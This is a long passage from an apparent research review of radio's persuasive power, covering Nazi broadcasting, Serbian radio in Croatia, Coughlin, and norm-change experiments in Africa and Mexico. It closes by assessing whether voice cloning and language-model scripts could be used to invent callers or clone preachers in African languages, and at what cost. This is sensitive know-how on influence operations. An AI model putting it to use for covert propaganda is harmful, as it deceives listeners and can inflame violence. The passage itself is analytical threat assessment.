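Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, claimed in August 1933 that his party could not have taken power without radio. Some historians think later writers believed him too readily. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) tested the claim against votes in more than 900 districts. Germany suits such a test because the political content of broadcasts reversed within weeks while the transmitters barely changed.

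From 1926 to 1928 German stations had to keep politics off the air. In 1929 the Nazis and other nationalists forced a referendum on rejecting the country's war reparations, and the government began using radio to argue against them. For the next three years ministers spoke often on the radio. Nazi politicians appeared only four times between 1923 and late January 1933. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and in the five weeks before the March election Nazi officials appeared 28 times, with Hitler speaking 16 of those times. They shut out every other party except their coalition partner.

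Much of Germany is flat, so hills alone do not vary the signal enough for a pure terrain design. Adena and colleagues therefore also used variation that came from each district's distance from the transmitters and from their power. They held constant whatever had guided engineers in choosing sites, mainly population and distance to the nearest city. Where they could follow the same district through several elections, they estimated:

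Nazi vote share = β × (slant × exposure) + (district effect) + (year effect) + (controls) + error

Slant is 0 in 1928, −1 from 1930 to 1932, when radio favoured the government, and +1 in 1933, when it favoured the Nazis. Exposure is either signal strength or the share of households with a radio subscription, as predicted from signal strength. A positive β means radio moved votes in the direction of its slant. This coding treats pro-government and pro-Nazi broadcasts as equally strong, because Adena and colleagues had no good measure of how strong each was.

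"Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany" finds that radio first reduced the Nazi vote and later increased it. In districts where expected radio subscriptions were 8.2 percentage points higher, the Nazi vote share grew by 1.8 points less between 1928 and 1930, and by 1 point more between November 1932 and March 1933. The paper estimates that without radio, the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%, and 41.0% in March 1933 instead of 43.9%.

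Adena and colleagues conclude that a month of Nazi broadcasting undid the effect of the previous four years. Their totals support a slightly weaker claim, since radio added 2.9 points to the Nazi vote in 1933, about 70% of the 4.1 points it had taken away in 1930. Repression also helped the party in 1933. The police had arrested Communist leaders, the government had suspended most civil liberties, and Nazi gangs were attacking Social Democratic meetings. The party's vote rose by almost 11 points in four months, and the broadcasts account for about a quarter of that rise.

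Two checks make it less likely that districts with good reception differed politically for other reasons. Signal strength did not predict the Nazi vote in 1928, before radio became political. When Adena and colleagues used the signal map from any single year for all elections, radio's effect on the Nazi vote still switched from negative in 1930 to positive in 1933, so new transmitters cannot explain the switch.

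If four voters listened to each subscribed radio, the persuasion rates were 36.8% for the government's message in 1930 and 9.8% for the Nazi message in 1933. The 1930 message was easier to follow. It was in effect "do not vote for extremists", so a listener could comply by choosing any other party or staying at home, whereas complying with the 1933 message meant voting for one particular party. The Nazi campaign was also short and aimed at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. The difference in rates therefore does not show that democrats made better propaganda.

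Adena and colleagues attribute to radio 58% of the people who joined the Nazi Party in its first months in power. The figure compares actual recruitment with estimated recruitment without a radio signal, in the 613 districts with membership records. It is credible that radio increased recruitment, but the size of the estimate is hard to accept at face value.

### Radio and denunciations

Once the Nazis had banned their rivals, election results no longer measured public opinion, so Adena and colleagues looked at acts that ordinary Germans could choose to commit. They counted Jews deported from each city up to 1942, because most of those cases began with a denunciation by a neighbour or a local official. They also counted openly anti-Semitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* between 1935 and 1938.

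Cities where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger had 21% more deportations, or about two and a half more people from the average city. They also sent 22% more letters, but this was only 0.4 of a letter per city. Radio had no significant effect on attacks on synagogues in the pogrom of November 1938. Party officials had organised that violence and carried out most of it, so persuading the public made little difference.

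These averages combine opposite effects from different cities. Among cities that had a Jewish community in the fourteenth century, Adena and colleagues compared those where a pogrom took place during the Black Death with those where none did. In the pogrom cities, radio's effect on deportations and letters was 2.6 to 3.8 times the national average. In the others, a stronger signal led to 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters. Propaganda there seems to have put people off the regime, and may have made some of them more willing to hide their neighbours.

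A second measure of hostility to Jews, the vote for a far-right party in 1924, also showed that radio worked best where that hostility was already common. This supports using events of 1349 as a guide to opinion in 1937, strange as that may seem. The 1924 measure did not show a backlash, but Adena and colleagues had not expected it to, because a low vote for one small party does not mean that a city was free of anti-Semitism. The evidence that propaganda harmed the Nazis therefore rests mainly on the medieval comparison.

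The backlash also implies that anti-Semitic radio changed how at least some listeners saw the Nazis or their Jewish neighbours. Telling people that the state would not punish them, as RTLM did in Rwanda, could explain why denunciations rose in some cities, but not why they fell in others.

### Serbian radio in Croatian villages

In Croatia, the main effect of Serbian radio was a backlash. Croats and Serbs fought a war from 1991 to 1995 that killed about 20,000 people, and Serbian forces occupied much of the border region. In *Cross-border media and nationalism*, DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2011) studied villages there more than a decade later. Serbia's public broadcaster, RTS, made nationalist programmes for audiences at home, but the signal crossed the border and Croats understand spoken Serbian.

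The researchers tried to pick up RTS on a portable radio in the centre of 139 villages and could hear it in 16. They also predicted signal strength from the terrain and the transmitters, as Yanagizawa-Drott did for Rwanda. They then asked 70 people on the streets of nine villages whether they listened. In places with reception, 74% said they listened to Serbian radio at least sometimes, compared with 38% elsewhere, where some people had better receivers or listened in other villages. Many seem to have tuned in for the music, including songs by popular singers from the Yugoslav years, which were restricted in public places in Croatia.

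In the 2007 election, extreme Croatian nationalist parties won about 7% of the vote in these villages. Reception of Serbian radio raised their share by 2.6 points, and the moderate nationalist party lost votes. Villages with reception were also about 40 percentage points more likely to have anti-Serb graffiti in the centre. Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no effect on voting, so good reception in general does not explain the result.

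DellaVigna and colleagues put the persuasion rate at 3 to 4%. The term is awkward here because RTS was not asking Croats to vote for Croatian extremists. The rate also depends on the answers of those 70 people, and the researchers warn that such a small sample may not be representative.

Other checks gave mixed results. The researchers found a similar effect in the 2011 election, but none in the 2003 election in the villages they had visited. They suggest this is because in 2003 engineers were still repairing war-damaged transmitters and many people were still living and voting in refugee camps. When they isolated the part of the signal that depends on hills, the effect shrank. It was no longer significant for reception on the portable radio, but it remained significant for predicted signal strength. Only 16 villages received the station, so a modest effect on votes is likely but its exact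 size is uncertain.

In an experiment that may show what angered listeners, DellaVigna and colleagues played recordings of about 15 minutes to 80 Croatian students in Vukovar, a city that Serbian forces had occupied. All the students heard the same two Croatian news items. One group then heard more Croatian news and music, another heard news and songs typical of the independent Serbian station B92, and the third heard news and songs typical of RTS. Both Serbian recordings made students more negative about Serbs, and the RTS recording had the stronger effect. Neither changed their opinion of Bosnians or Hungarians. The students' preference for the extreme nationalist party rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount.

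None of the news items in the recordings mentioned the war between Serbs and Croats, but one RTS song celebrated a Serbian paramilitary commander accused of war crimes in Croatia. Anyone who monitored only the news on a station like this would miss some of its most provocative content.

### A priest against a president

In these studies, the single broadcaster with the highest persuasion rate was Charles Coughlin, an American Catholic priest. His weekly programme mixed attacks on bankers with anti-Semitism and sympathy for fascism, and had about 30 million listeners in the 1930s. He supported President Franklin Roosevelt at first, but by the 1936 election he was campaigning against him.

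In *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, Wang (2021) used the terrain design to measure Coughlin's effect on that election. A one standard deviation increase in exposure cut Roosevelt's vote share by about two percentage points, according to *Tianyi Wang*, a ScienceNews profile of the economist. On the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Wang put the persuasion rate at about 28%, compared with about 11% for Fox News and 6 to 20% for news media in most other studies.

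Roosevelt still won in a landslide, and the party Coughlin had helped found got only about 2% of the national vote. Coughlin evidently turned listeners against the president much more easily than he won them over to his own candidate. The gap between the two German persuasion rates fits this pattern.

Coughlin's influence was greater among Catholics, and it lasted after he left the air. Wang also found that places more exposed to the programme were more likely to form a local branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation. A Catholic priest has an authority among Catholics that other broadcasters lack, which probably explains part of the 28% persuasion rate. Coughlin was also exceptional, and researchers studied him because he was famous. A typical preacher or talk-show host is likely to have a much lower persuasion rate.

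### Partisan radio in newer democracies

Germany and the United States had high literacy and many newspapers. Evidence from poorer and newer democracies better reflects conditions today in places with low literacy, and much of it comes from experiments in which researchers decided who heard what.

Commuters in Ghana's shared minibuses, known as tro-tros, listen to whatever the driver has on. In *Moderation from Bias*, Conroy-Krutz and Moehler (2014) randomly assigned these vehicles to play live talk radio from a pro-government, pro-opposition or neutral station, or to play no radio.

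Passengers who heard the other side's station became more moderate, which suggests its arguments persuaded some of them. Passengers who heard their own side's station did not become more extreme. Partisan broadcasts also made passengers more likely to display national symbols rather than party ones. Conroy-Krutz and Moehler argue that people in a new democracy often have weaker party loyalties, so they are less inclined to reject an argument because of who makes it.

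The result is encouraging, but the minibus passengers could not change the station, while people at home can. The experiment also measured reactions to a single journey, so it cannot show what happens when someone hears one party's station every day for a year, which is much closer to what happened in Germany and Croatia.

In *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025) ran a seven-month trial that encouraged people in Türkiye to follow online news from the other political side. Participants consumed more of the outlets they were assigned, and their views became more moderate. The trial is only indirect evidence about radio, because the outlets were online and participants might have avoided them without encouragement.

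Debates between candidates had a similar effect in Ghana's 2016 parliamentary election. *The moderating effect of debates on political attitudes* reports that strong party supporters who saw a debate became more favourable to the opposing party's candidate and less likely to vote for their own. Information about policy changed their minds the most. A follow-up survey found that the change lasted where the parties were evenly matched but faded in party strongholds, perhaps because voters there were surrounded by supporters of one party.

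A policy brief by EGAP, a network of researchers who run experiments on governance, reports that hearing a candidate debate had the same effect as watching it. Radio could therefore bring debates to people without a television. According to the brief, debates mainly affected people who already supported a party and had little effect on undecided voters.

State radio under a military government may be less persuasive than its owners hope. After soldiers seized power in Mali in 2012, the political scientists Jaimie Bleck and Kristin Michelitch ran a field experiment that exposed people in remote villages to the state broadcaster. The exposure strengthened their sense of national identity but did little to raise support for the junta. The villages had poor access to other media, so one might expect propaganda to work best there.

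Radio also influences elections by spreading facts. Larreguy and Marshall (2019) reviewed research on media in developing countries and conclude that election results respond to what the media reveal about candidates as well as to editorial slant. A well-known study by the economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan examined Brazil, where the federal government audited the spending of municipalities chosen by lottery and published the findings. Mayors whose audits revealed corruption did worse in the next election if the report came out before the vote, and the damage was greater in municipalities with a local radio station. The lottery did not determine which towns had a station, so differences in wealth or organisation between towns may explain some of that gap.

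Political advertisements can help weaker parties. A 2007 reform in Mexico gave parties advertising slots under common rules, but broadcasts cross state borders, so neighbouring precincts heard different mixes of advertisements. Horacio Larreguy, John Marshall and James Snyder used these differences to estimate their effect on votes. Advertisements on AM radio raised the vote for two challenger parties, the PAN and the PRD, but not for the PRI, which had governed Mexico for most of the twentieth century. They worked best where voters knew little about politics and one party faced weak competition. Many rural areas with low literacy meet these conditions, so a radio message may have more influence there than in a capital city.

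### From the 1930s to crowded airwaves

The studies that give persuasion rates differ in who controlled the station, who else was on air and how long people listened.

| Election | Study | Who controlled the content | Rivals on air | Length of exposure | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, September 1930 | Adena and colleagues | Government of the day | Main parties, except Nazis and Communists | About a year | 36.8% |
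| Germany, March 1933 | Adena and colleagues | Nazi-led government | Almost none | Five weeks | 9.8% |
| United States, 1936 | Wang | A priest with his own programme | Many | Years, though hostile to Roosevelt only later | About 28% |
| Croatia, 2007 | DellaVigna and colleagues | Neighbouring state | Many local Croatian stations | Years | 3–4% |

The rates do not rise steadily with length of exposure or fall with competition. Competition evidently does not protect people who tune in to a particular speaker, since Coughlin persuaded a large share of his listeners despite the many private stations and a president who was himself a skilled radio speaker. What listeners already believed seems to matter more. Coughlin did best among Catholics and Nazi radio did best in cities with a history of anti-Semitism, while Serbian radio pushed Croats towards Serbia's opponents.

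Competition has a much clearer effect on how many people tune in to each station. Suppose half the voters in an area hear a station, 70% of them do not already support its party, and the persuasion rate is 10%. The station then adds 3.5 percentage points to the party's vote (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.1), a little more than Nazi radio added in 1933. If there are dozens of stations and only 5% of voters hear this one, the gain is 0.35 points. For most stations in a market as crowded as Ghana's Ashanti region, the gain is probably closer to 0.35 points than to 3.5.

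The German and American results from the 1930s may not hold today. Radio was new then, and listeners had had little time to learn to distrust it. The Depression had also made people anxious, which may have made propaganda more effective. Adena and colleagues found that propaganda's effect on denunciations was about twice as large in places where land ownership was one standard deviation more unequal than average, and they interpret this to mean that economic anxiety made people more receptive.

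Germany's radio audience was also different. In 1933 only about a quarter of households in the average German district had a radio subscription, and they were more likely to be urban and well off. They could check a broadcast against a newspaper, which many radio listeners in rural Africa cannot do. If a second source of news protects people from persuasion, as the Rwandan evidence on schooling tentatively suggests, the same broadcast could persuade more of its listeners there than it did in Germany, even though each station has a smaller share of the audience.

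A government can quickly make a competitive radio market resemble Germany's in 1933 again by closing rival stations or forcing them to carry its programmes. An owner with many frequencies, or a supplier whose programmes air on dozens of small stations, could reach a similar share of voters without any change in the law, and listeners might not realise that the programmes came from one source.

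## Does radio change what people think is normal?

Many choices depend on what the neighbours will think. People may follow a custom they dislike because everyone else seems to approve of it. A perceived norm is what a person believes others in the community do or approve of. Several experiments suggest that radio can change perceived norms even when it doesn't change people's own convictions.

### A soap opera in Rwanda

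Ten years after the genocide, the organisation LaBenevolencija produced a Rwandan radio soap opera called *Musekeweya*, or "New Dawn". It follows two fictional communities that quarrel over land and government favours until one attacks the other. Censors would not have allowed any mention of Hutu and Tutsi, but the parallel was easy to see. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace, defying leaders who want war. Other characters explain the roots of violence and the symptoms of trauma.

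Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, tested whether the radio drama New Dawn changed listeners' beliefs, their sense of what was normal, or their behaviour. She matched 12 communities in pairs and randomly assigned one of each pair to hear New Dawn and the other to hear a soap opera about health and AIDS. She picked 40 adults at random in each community. Once a month for a year, research assistants brought a portable stereo and played four 20-minute episodes, so each group heard about 16 hours of drama. New Dawn was also on national radio, so Paluck asked the health groups not to listen to it and promised them tapes of the whole series afterwards.

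After a year, listeners' beliefs had not moved in the direction the programme's writers wanted. New Dawn and comparison groups gave nearly the same answers on whether violence builds up gradually and whether bystanders share the blame. New Dawn listeners were less likely to think that traumatised people can recover, and more likely to say that "evil people" cause violence (17.4% against 4.9%), contrary to the programme's message that ordinary people can become violent. Paluck suggests that people resist messages about things they have lived through, and one participant said the killing "fell upon us like a sudden rain".

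Answers about how people should behave did change. After a year of New Dawn, someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of telling their children to marry within their own group had about a 40% chance. The belief that people should speak up when they disagree grew by a similar amount. Listeners were also more likely to say that people should talk about their traumatic experiences.

Paluck tested behaviour at the farewell party, when she gave each community the stereo and a set of tapes to share. Usually someone proposed handing them to the local authority, and in the health groups the discussion tended to end there. Observers recorded one dissenting proposal and one comment about the group's ability to cooperate across the six health groups, compared with seven of each across the six New Dawn groups. J-PAL's *Using Media to Change Norms and Behaviors in Post-Genocide Rwanda* also reports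 that listeners deferred less to local officials when solving local problems. Many accounts of the genocide partly attribute its speed to a habit of obeying officials, so this change matters if it lasted.

Seven against one is a small count, though, and two of the six pairs showed no difference in dissent. The survey also measured perceived norms only loosely. Several of its statements are about what respondents think is right or would advise. Both groups gave the same answers to the one statement that plainly describes their neighbours, "There is mistrust in my community".

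The clearest change was in what people would say in front of others. In private interviews, listeners to both programs admitted to mistrust. When researchers asked again in front of other villagers, 39% of comments from listeners to the health program flatly denied any mistrust, compared with 7% from listeners to New Dawn.

### A talk show that made things worse

Paluck then ran a year-long experiment in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo during an armed conflict. In a random half of the region's broadcast areas, stations aired a soap opera and a talk show that asked listeners to consider tolerant opinions and other groups' points of view. In the other half, they aired only the soap opera.

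*Is it better not to talk?* (2010) reports that talk-show listeners discussed more but were also more intolerant, more mindful of grievances and less likely to help community members they disliked. An early summary, which the economist Chris Blattman quoted on his blog, reports some gains in democratic attitudes, but also more approval of violence in politics and smaller donations of food aid across ethnic lines.

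Because both halves heard the soap opera, the experiment measures only what the talk show added. A later study of a peace drama in the same region, *Do Mass Media Interventions Effectively Promote Peace in Contexts of Ongoing Violence?* (2015), found mixed effects among 1,522 people. Reminding them of the drama made them more aware that other groups had also suffered.

Discussion can push a group further in the direction it already leans, which psychologists call group polarisation. The Rwandan groups also spent nearly two-thirds of the time after each session discussing the programme, but showed no sign of such a backlash. Rwanda was at peace by then and restricted open talk about ethnicity, while the Congolese were discussing enemies who might still attack them. Blattman asked whether a different host or different topics would have changed the result, and a study of a single talk show can't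 answer that.

### Why it matters who else is listening

When people hear a programme over a village loudspeaker, they know that their neighbours heard it too, and that their neighbours know they heard it. This is called common knowledge, and it matters whenever people will act only if they expect others to act.

In a hypothetical village, all 100 families privately dislike marrying off young daughters, but each will refuse a match only if it expects at least 40 others to refuse. A visitor who talks to each family separately will not change anything, because each still thinks it would stand alone. If the families hear the same argument together, each can expect others to act on it, and the custom may collapse without anyone changing their mind about it.

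In 2013 a researcher working with UNESCO's Mexican office tested this idea in San Bartolomé Quialana, an indigenous village of about 2,500 people in Oaxaca. They used a 57-minute soap opera in which a loving husband gradually becomes violent, and broadcast it once from the loudspeaker on the town hall. Steep slopes kept the sound from part of the village, much as hills block FM radio. This allowed the researcher to compare four groups:

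- Some households within earshot received a random invitation to listen together in the cafeteria next to the town hall.
- Other households within earshot could hear the loudspeaker from home.
- Some households out of earshot received the drama on a CD, and the interviewers hinted that they might be the only ones to get it.
- The remaining households out of earshot received nothing.

Interviewers surveyed 340 people over the next few days. The CD had no measurable effect, although every household that received it reported playing it. People invited to the cafeteria were 20 percentage points more likely than those given the CD to sign a petition for a support group on violence against women, and 20 points more likely to say they would step in or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife. These effects appeared even though only about a quarter of the invited households sent anyone.

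The script included lines saying that the people of Quialana think beating women is wrong. People who listened alone did not become more likely to think that the village rejected violence, but people within reach of the loudspeaker did, even if they heard it from home, though the evidence that people would act differently was stronger for those with an invitation.

The public broadcast also made people more pessimistic about whether the next generation of men would be less violent. Listeners may have learned from the drama that violence was common, and it showed them nothing they could do about it.

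The experiment covered one village, one broadcast and a few days. The researcher could randomly assign invitations and CDs but not where people lived, so people within earshot may have differed from the rest. Results were similar when the analysis included only households within 300 metres of the town hall.

Common knowledge also matters for correcting mistakes. In *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior*, a study of 5,200 women in Kyrgyzstan, Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues (2025) argue that privately telling people what others really think may not change their behaviour, because they may still expect everyone else to be mistaken. A station that privately corrects a false story for a few callers would have the same problem.

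Local stations may create common knowledge more easily than national ones. *Local Media and the Shaping of Social Norms* (González-Torres, 2022), a study of community radio during Guinea's Ebola epidemic, suggests that this is because locally relevant information becomes known to everyone in the community. For voice notes, the audience probably matters as much as the format. A voice note played alone resembles the CD, while one that is played aloud in a market or reaches a whole group chat is closer to the loudspeaker.

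### Ordinary radio and a campaign in Burkina Faso

These experiments used programmes that aimed to change norms. In rural Burkina Faso, ordinary local radio changed behaviour without that aim. *Mass Media and Contraception Use* (Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen, 2026) reports on an experiment there with 16 community stations serving areas with about 5 million people.

The researchers chose 8 stations at random to air a family planning campaign from June 2016 to December 2018, while the other 8 kept their usual programmes. They also gave solar-powered radios to randomly chosen women in households that had none. Comparing women with and without new radios in both campaign and non-campaign areas separates the effect of having a radio from the effect of the campaign.

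Murray, who helped design the study but did not handle the data, works for Development Media International, the charity that ran the campaign. Stations broadcast ten 90-second spots a day and three hour-long phone-in programmes a week, many of them about fears of side effects. These aired in the morning and evening, when most women listen.

In campaign areas, women chosen to receive a radio were 5.3 percentage points more likely to use modern contraception than those not chosen. In areas with ordinary programmes, they were 4.6 points less likely. If the radios had no effect, chance would produce a gap as large as 4.6 points about 4% of the time. The women reported just over an hour of extra listening a week, so a modest amount of everyday radio seems to have mattered.

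None of the stations had a conservative agenda, and all 16 had agreed to air the campaign. In areas with ordinary programmes, the new radios did not make women more likely to believe that contraception causes sterility, or change how many children they wanted. The drop was largest, at 8.7 points, among women who initially wanted no more children but were not using contraception.

Glennerster and colleagues think the radios put these women under pressure to behave like their neighbours, most of whom did not use contraception. Debates and call-in shows filled 17% of peak airtime on the ordinary stations, and men presented 83% of peak programming. Station managers recalled callers condemning family planning, and hosts felt unprepared to contradict them. One typical view was "A woman cannot adopt a method without her husband's consent."

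This explanation is a conjecture, because the researchers did not randomly vary the call-in shows. Women with new radios also expressed somewhat less liberal views about gender, but that result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Still, the explanation fits what happened in Congo, where a programme that encouraged people to talk also strengthened attitudes its makers disliked.

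The campaign worked mainly by correcting false beliefs. The share of women who thought modern contraception causes sterility fell from 26% to 17%, and the share who thought it causes sickness fell from 38% to 30%. Views on gender and ideal family size did not change. Use of modern contraception among all women in the campaign areas, with or without a new radio, was 5.1 percentage points higher than elsewhere, which gives a persuasion rate of 8.1%.

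Records from 838 health centres support the women's own reports. Centres in campaign areas gave out about 11% more injectable contraceptives. The share of women who had given birth in the previous year also seems to have fallen, from 17.4% to 15.9%, though that estimate is less certain.

The results probably differ from New Dawn's because they concern a different kind of belief. Rwandans could judge a message about how violence begins against their own memories. Most people cannot check for themselves whether an implant makes women sterile, so they may more readily accept a confident answer on the radio. If so, false health claims may also be easier to spread than new opinions about neighbours, although these experiments broadcast only accurate information.

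The campaign also took airtime from debates and call-in shows, whose share of peak airtime fell from 19% to 11%. Part of its benefit may come from putting fewer callers on air. Glennerster and colleagues think the new information mattered more, because ordinary programmes alone had not changed what women knew.

### Fifteen months after a drama

Most of these studies measured effects at the end of a programme or soon after it. *A Radio Drama's Effects on Attitudes Toward Early and Forced Marriage* (Green, Groves and colleagues, 2023) also measured them much later. The researchers invited 1,200 rural Tanzanians to hear either a two-hour drama about forced marriage or a placebo programme, and 83% came. They chose at random which programme each village heard. Interviewers spoke to nearly all of them two weeks later and again 15 months after that.

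Two weeks after hearing the drama in a single afternoon, people were more opposed to forced marriage, and their perceived norms had shifted in the same direction. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Radio Program on Challenging Early and Forced Marriage* reports that 98.8% of them rejected forced marriage, compared with 94% of the placebo group. Fifteen months later the gap was 2.5 points, about half its original size.

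The 4.8-point rise implies a persuasion rate of 80%, but the rate is that high only because almost everyone already agreed. Some people may have learned which answer the interviewers hoped for. The drama changed what villagers said, but these figures do not show whether fewer girls had to marry.

Similar Tanzanian trials suggest that dramas can change what people want from politicians. *A Radio Drama's Effects on HIV Attitudes and Policy Priorities* (Green, Groves and Manda, 2023) reports that a two-hour drama may have increased demand for HIV care close to home. *Radio Dramas Can Build Political Support for Environmental Protection* (Rahmani, Emmanuel and colleagues, 2024) bases the conclusion in its title on a trial in which 1,360 people from 34 villages heard either a placebo or a story about villagers who fight a corrupt deal between developers and an official.

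### State radio and ethnic identity in Rwanda

Where people fear the government, it is hard to tell whether their views have changed or they are just being cautious. Rwanda's government under Paul Kagame controls the media, teaches that people are Rwandans and no longer Hutu or Tutsi, and jails people for "genocide ideology". Critics argue that any improvement in ethnic relations is a show people put on to avoid official attention.

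In *Erasing Ethnicity?*, Blouin and Mukand (2019) used the terrain design to study Radio Rwanda among 438 people in 52 villages. They controlled for the villages' earlier RTLM coverage and genocide prosecutions. Asking about ethnicity directly is usually forbidden, so they counted people as Tutsi if they were eligible for the government's fund for genocide survivors.

Participants saw pictures of Hutu and Tutsi men, each with a neutral statement, and later had to remember who had said what. People who sort others by ethnicity tend to confuse one Hutu with another, or one Tutsi with another. Residents of villages with Radio Rwanda reception were 10 to 13 percentage points less likely to sort the men by ethnicity. They were also about 16 points more likely to choose someone of the other ethnicity as a partner for a shared task.

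In a game where players hand money to a partner and trust them to return some of it, private offers to partners from another ethnic group were 47% higher in villages with radio reception. In villages without reception, people offered over 25% more in public than in private, which suggests the extra money was for show. In villages with reception, public and private offers were about the same.

Blouin and Mukand conclude that the change is genuine. But people who often hear on the radio that ethnic prejudice is a crime might also be careful in a "private" game run by strangers. The memory test is more convincing, because people can't easily control their mistakes. These results suggest that a government can use radio to change how much ethnicity matters to people, which could be dangerous if it wanted more division.

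### A sheikh on the radio

Only one of the experiments here tested a message from a trusted, named speaker. It took place in Maiduguri, the Nigerian city where the extremist group Boko Haram began. Thousands of its fighters had escaped, surrendered or been captured, and many residents did not want them back. In earlier interviews, people had said they would look to their leaders for guidance. One said, "If our leaders said to welcome them back, we would" (quoted in a conference presentation, Blair 2022).

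In *Trusted authorities can change minds and shift norms during conflict* (2021), Blair, Littman and colleagues worked with a senior cleric, Sheikh Goni Muhammad Sa'ad Ngamdu. He recorded a message in Hausa and Kanuri, the two main local languages. He spoke about forgiveness in religious texts, said he forgave repentant fighters, and asked his followers to do the same.

Between August and October 2018, interviewers visited 1,452 Muslim adults, about half of whom had no formal education. Each participant gathered a few relatives or neighbours, and the interviewer played a recording through a speaker. A randomly chosen half heard the sheikh, and the rest heard a hygiene programme without a religious leader. The interviewer then questioned the participant in private about an imaginary former fighter who wanted to come home.

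| Outcome | Hygiene programme | Sheikh's message |
|---|---|---|
| Would let him stay in the community | 60% | 70% |
| Would deal with him, such as by trading (average of six questions) | 53% | 62% |
| Thinks neighbours and local leaders would accept him (average of three questions) | 56% | 63% |
| Angry about what he did | 36% | 34% |
| Afraid of what he might do | 53% | 53% |

The small change in anger could easily be chance, but the first three differences are very unlikely to be. Of every 100 people, 40 would otherwise have refused to let the man stay, and the sheikh won over 10 of them, a persuasion rate of 25%. This is close to Coughlin's 28%, but Coughlin changed votes, while the people in Maiduguri answered questions a few minutes after a short recording. For safety reasons, the researchers could not return to see whether the effect lasted. They think one short message may well not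 have a lasting effect, but repeated messages might.

The results also don't show how much of the effect came from the sheikh and how much from the religious argument. Comparing people by their trust in religious leaders could not separate the two, because 97% of those who heard the hygiene programme trusted such leaders. The announcer introduced the sheikh by name, so the message could work even if nobody recognised his voice. A voice clone that relies only on listeners recognising the voice might do worse.

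Trusted speakers do not always persuade. Blair and colleagues cite an experiment in Burkina Faso in which appeals from religious leaders did not change adolescents' attitudes to violent extremism. In Maiduguri, several religious leaders were already calling for forgiveness in sermons and on the radio, so the sheikh was repeating a view that people had heard before. If he had called for revenge, listeners might have been shocked or suspicious.

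### From helpful messages to harmful ones

Researchers cannot ethically broadcast a year of hate radio as an experiment, so they judge harmful broadcasts partly from studies of helpful ones. Both should influence people through common knowledge. People who hear that violence is acceptable, and know that their neighbours heard it too, may expect less disapproval if they attack someone. Paluck notes that research on the Rwandan genocide found many killers did not act out of personal hatred. Officials, peers and the media, including RTLM, had made killing seem normal and necessary. If so, a broadcaster can do harm without making listeners hate anyone.

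Survey answers from these trials are less reliable. People who have just heard a charity's drama about tolerance can guess which answers will please the interviewer, so the measured effects may be too large. After a hateful programme, the same wish to please would hide some of the effect. The evidence from Burkina Faso and from the memory test in Rwanda is stronger because it does not rely entirely on survey answers.

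The researchers also brought the stereo and drinks to the Rwandan groups, and 35 to 40 of the 40 participants came each month. A harmful station has to attract its audience without that help and compete with other voices, as the election studies showed.

A community's existing norms matter too. Paluck suggests that New Dawn succeeded partly because Rwandans already valued cooperation and had once celebrated intermarriage. A hostile message would probably spread more easily where many people already shared the hostility. Elsewhere it could provoke a backlash, as Nazi radio did in some German cities.

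The results from Burkina Faso suggest that listeners may take a few callers' views for public opinion. If so, a station could pressure people by inventing callers who make a minority view sound common. None of these trials tested fake callers, whose effect would depend on whether listeners believed they were real neighbours.

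## What can speech synthesis do in the languages radio uses, and what does it cost?

An invented caller or a cloned preacher has to speak the audience's language well enough to pass for a real person. At the end of 2026, software can do this in Swahili and Hindi, but listeners still rate synthetic Yoruba and Shona well below recordings of people. Cost is a much smaller obstacle, at a few hundred dollars for a month of talk.

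### From text to sound

Most text-to-speech software works in three stages, as King explains in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2025). First it converts the text into something close to its spoken form, so that "£1.99" becomes "one pound ninety-nine". Next, an acoustic model trained on recordings and their transcripts predicts how the words should sound. A final component turns that prediction into audio.

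Writing leaves out much of what a speaker has to decide, such as which of the three words to stress in "I like apples". Older systems learned an average of all the ways people say a sentence, which made them sound flat or muffled. Current systems generate one plausible reading at random, so they sound more natural but are less predictable.

Many of the newest systems work like the language models behind chatbots. They represent speech as a sequence of short coded units and predict each unit from the ones before it. Developers train them on roughly 10,000 to 100,000 hours of transcribed speech, mostly from the web. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025) had only 19 hours of usable recordings in Dholuo, apart from Bible readings. Dholuo is a Kenyan language with about 5 million native speakers.

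### Copying a voice

To copy a person's voice, developers once had to add that person's recordings to a system while building it. In the method now most common in research, the model has already learned from many speakers how voices differ. A short sample of a new speaker steers its output towards that voice as it generates speech, without changing the model. King thinks the term "voice cloning" probably came from researchers who made synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease.

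Voice conversion software starts from one person's speech instead of text and produces the same words in another person's voice. This could matter in languages with few recordings, because a native speaker supplies the pronunciation and dialect. But pitch and timing carry both the words and the speaker's identity, so it is hard to change the voice while keeping the words. This is probably hardest in languages where pitch distinguishes words. In August 2025 the voice company ElevenLabs listed 29 languages for its conversion tool in *Models*, none from sub-Saharan Africa.

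### Who writes the script?

A station that generates its own talk also needs a script, which a language model can write directly in the local language or translate from English. DeRenzi and colleagues asked several models for sentences of 5 to 15 words in ten African languages, each with an English translation. Native-speaking linguists rated how readable and natural each sentence was, from 1 to 7, and marked notable translation errors. The table gives the results for the model with the highest readability score in each language.

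| Language | Readability (out of 7) | Sentences with a notable translation error |
|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 6.14 | 25% |
| Bambara | 6.08 | 21% |
| Northern Somali | 6.06 | 33% |
| Dholuo | 5.91 | 48% |
| Chichewa | 5.88 | 13% |
| Wolof | 5.77 | 31% |
| Hausa | 5.67 | 42% |
| Twi | 5.53 | 54% |
| Kinande | 3.61 | 79% |
| Kanuri | 2.67 | 58% |

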